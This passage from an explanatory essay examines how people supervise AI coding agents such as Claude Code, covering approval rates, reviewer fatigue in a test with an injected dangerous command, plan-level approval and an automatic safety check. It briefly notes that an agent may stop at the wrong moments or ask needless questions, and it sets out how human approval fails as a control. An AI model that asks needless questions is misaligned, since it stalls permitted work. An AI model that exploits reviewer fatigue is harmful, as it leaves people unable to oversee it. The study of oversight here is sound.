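About 59% of the stops (the first, third and fifth rows) therefore concerned what the user wanted, and 33% concerned information or access that the agent lacked. Anthropic takes the increase with complexity as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. To check whether it does, researchers would need to know how many answers changed what the agent did and how often it went ahead when a question would have changed the result, neither of which can be learned from a count of questions.

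People also supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Many seem to have stopped approving steps in advance and started watching for trouble. This works well for code that they can correct afterwards, but it would work badly for Ana's letter, because interrupting the assistant after it had sent the letter would be too late. Irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared to make up only 0.8% of those Anthropic examined on its public developer interface, so an assistant could ask before each one without asking very often.

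People answer less carefully when they are asked often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission; Anthropic had earlier reported 93%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people weren't checking them. A controlled test gives better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work in a coding environment, and partway through each session it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests.

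Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most such requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people approve carelessly. The testers might also have read more closely if they had been protecting their own projects. Still, the decline over a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit, and it makes a weekly total of approvals a poor record of what someone agreed to. If Ana had approved 60 small requests by Friday afternoon, her tap on "send the acceptance letter?" might be very weak evidence that she wanted to send it.

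The same data suggests that people consider some questions more carefully than others. When Claude Code presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single actions. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but they also let people see what they are agreeing to, which a single command often doesn't. Ana is more likely to give a considered answer to a question such as "Shall I accept, which means starting in March and finding care for your father by then?" than to a request to approve an outgoing email.

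Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the company had shown to the testers. For that task, a machine's judgement gave much better protection than a person's approval. The check didn't need to know the user's values, because a command that destroys someone's files is bad for almost anyone. A similar check could stop Ana's assistant from sending her bank details to a stranger, but it couldn't approve the acceptance letter for her, because the letter is harmless in itself and is a mistake only if she doesn't want to go.
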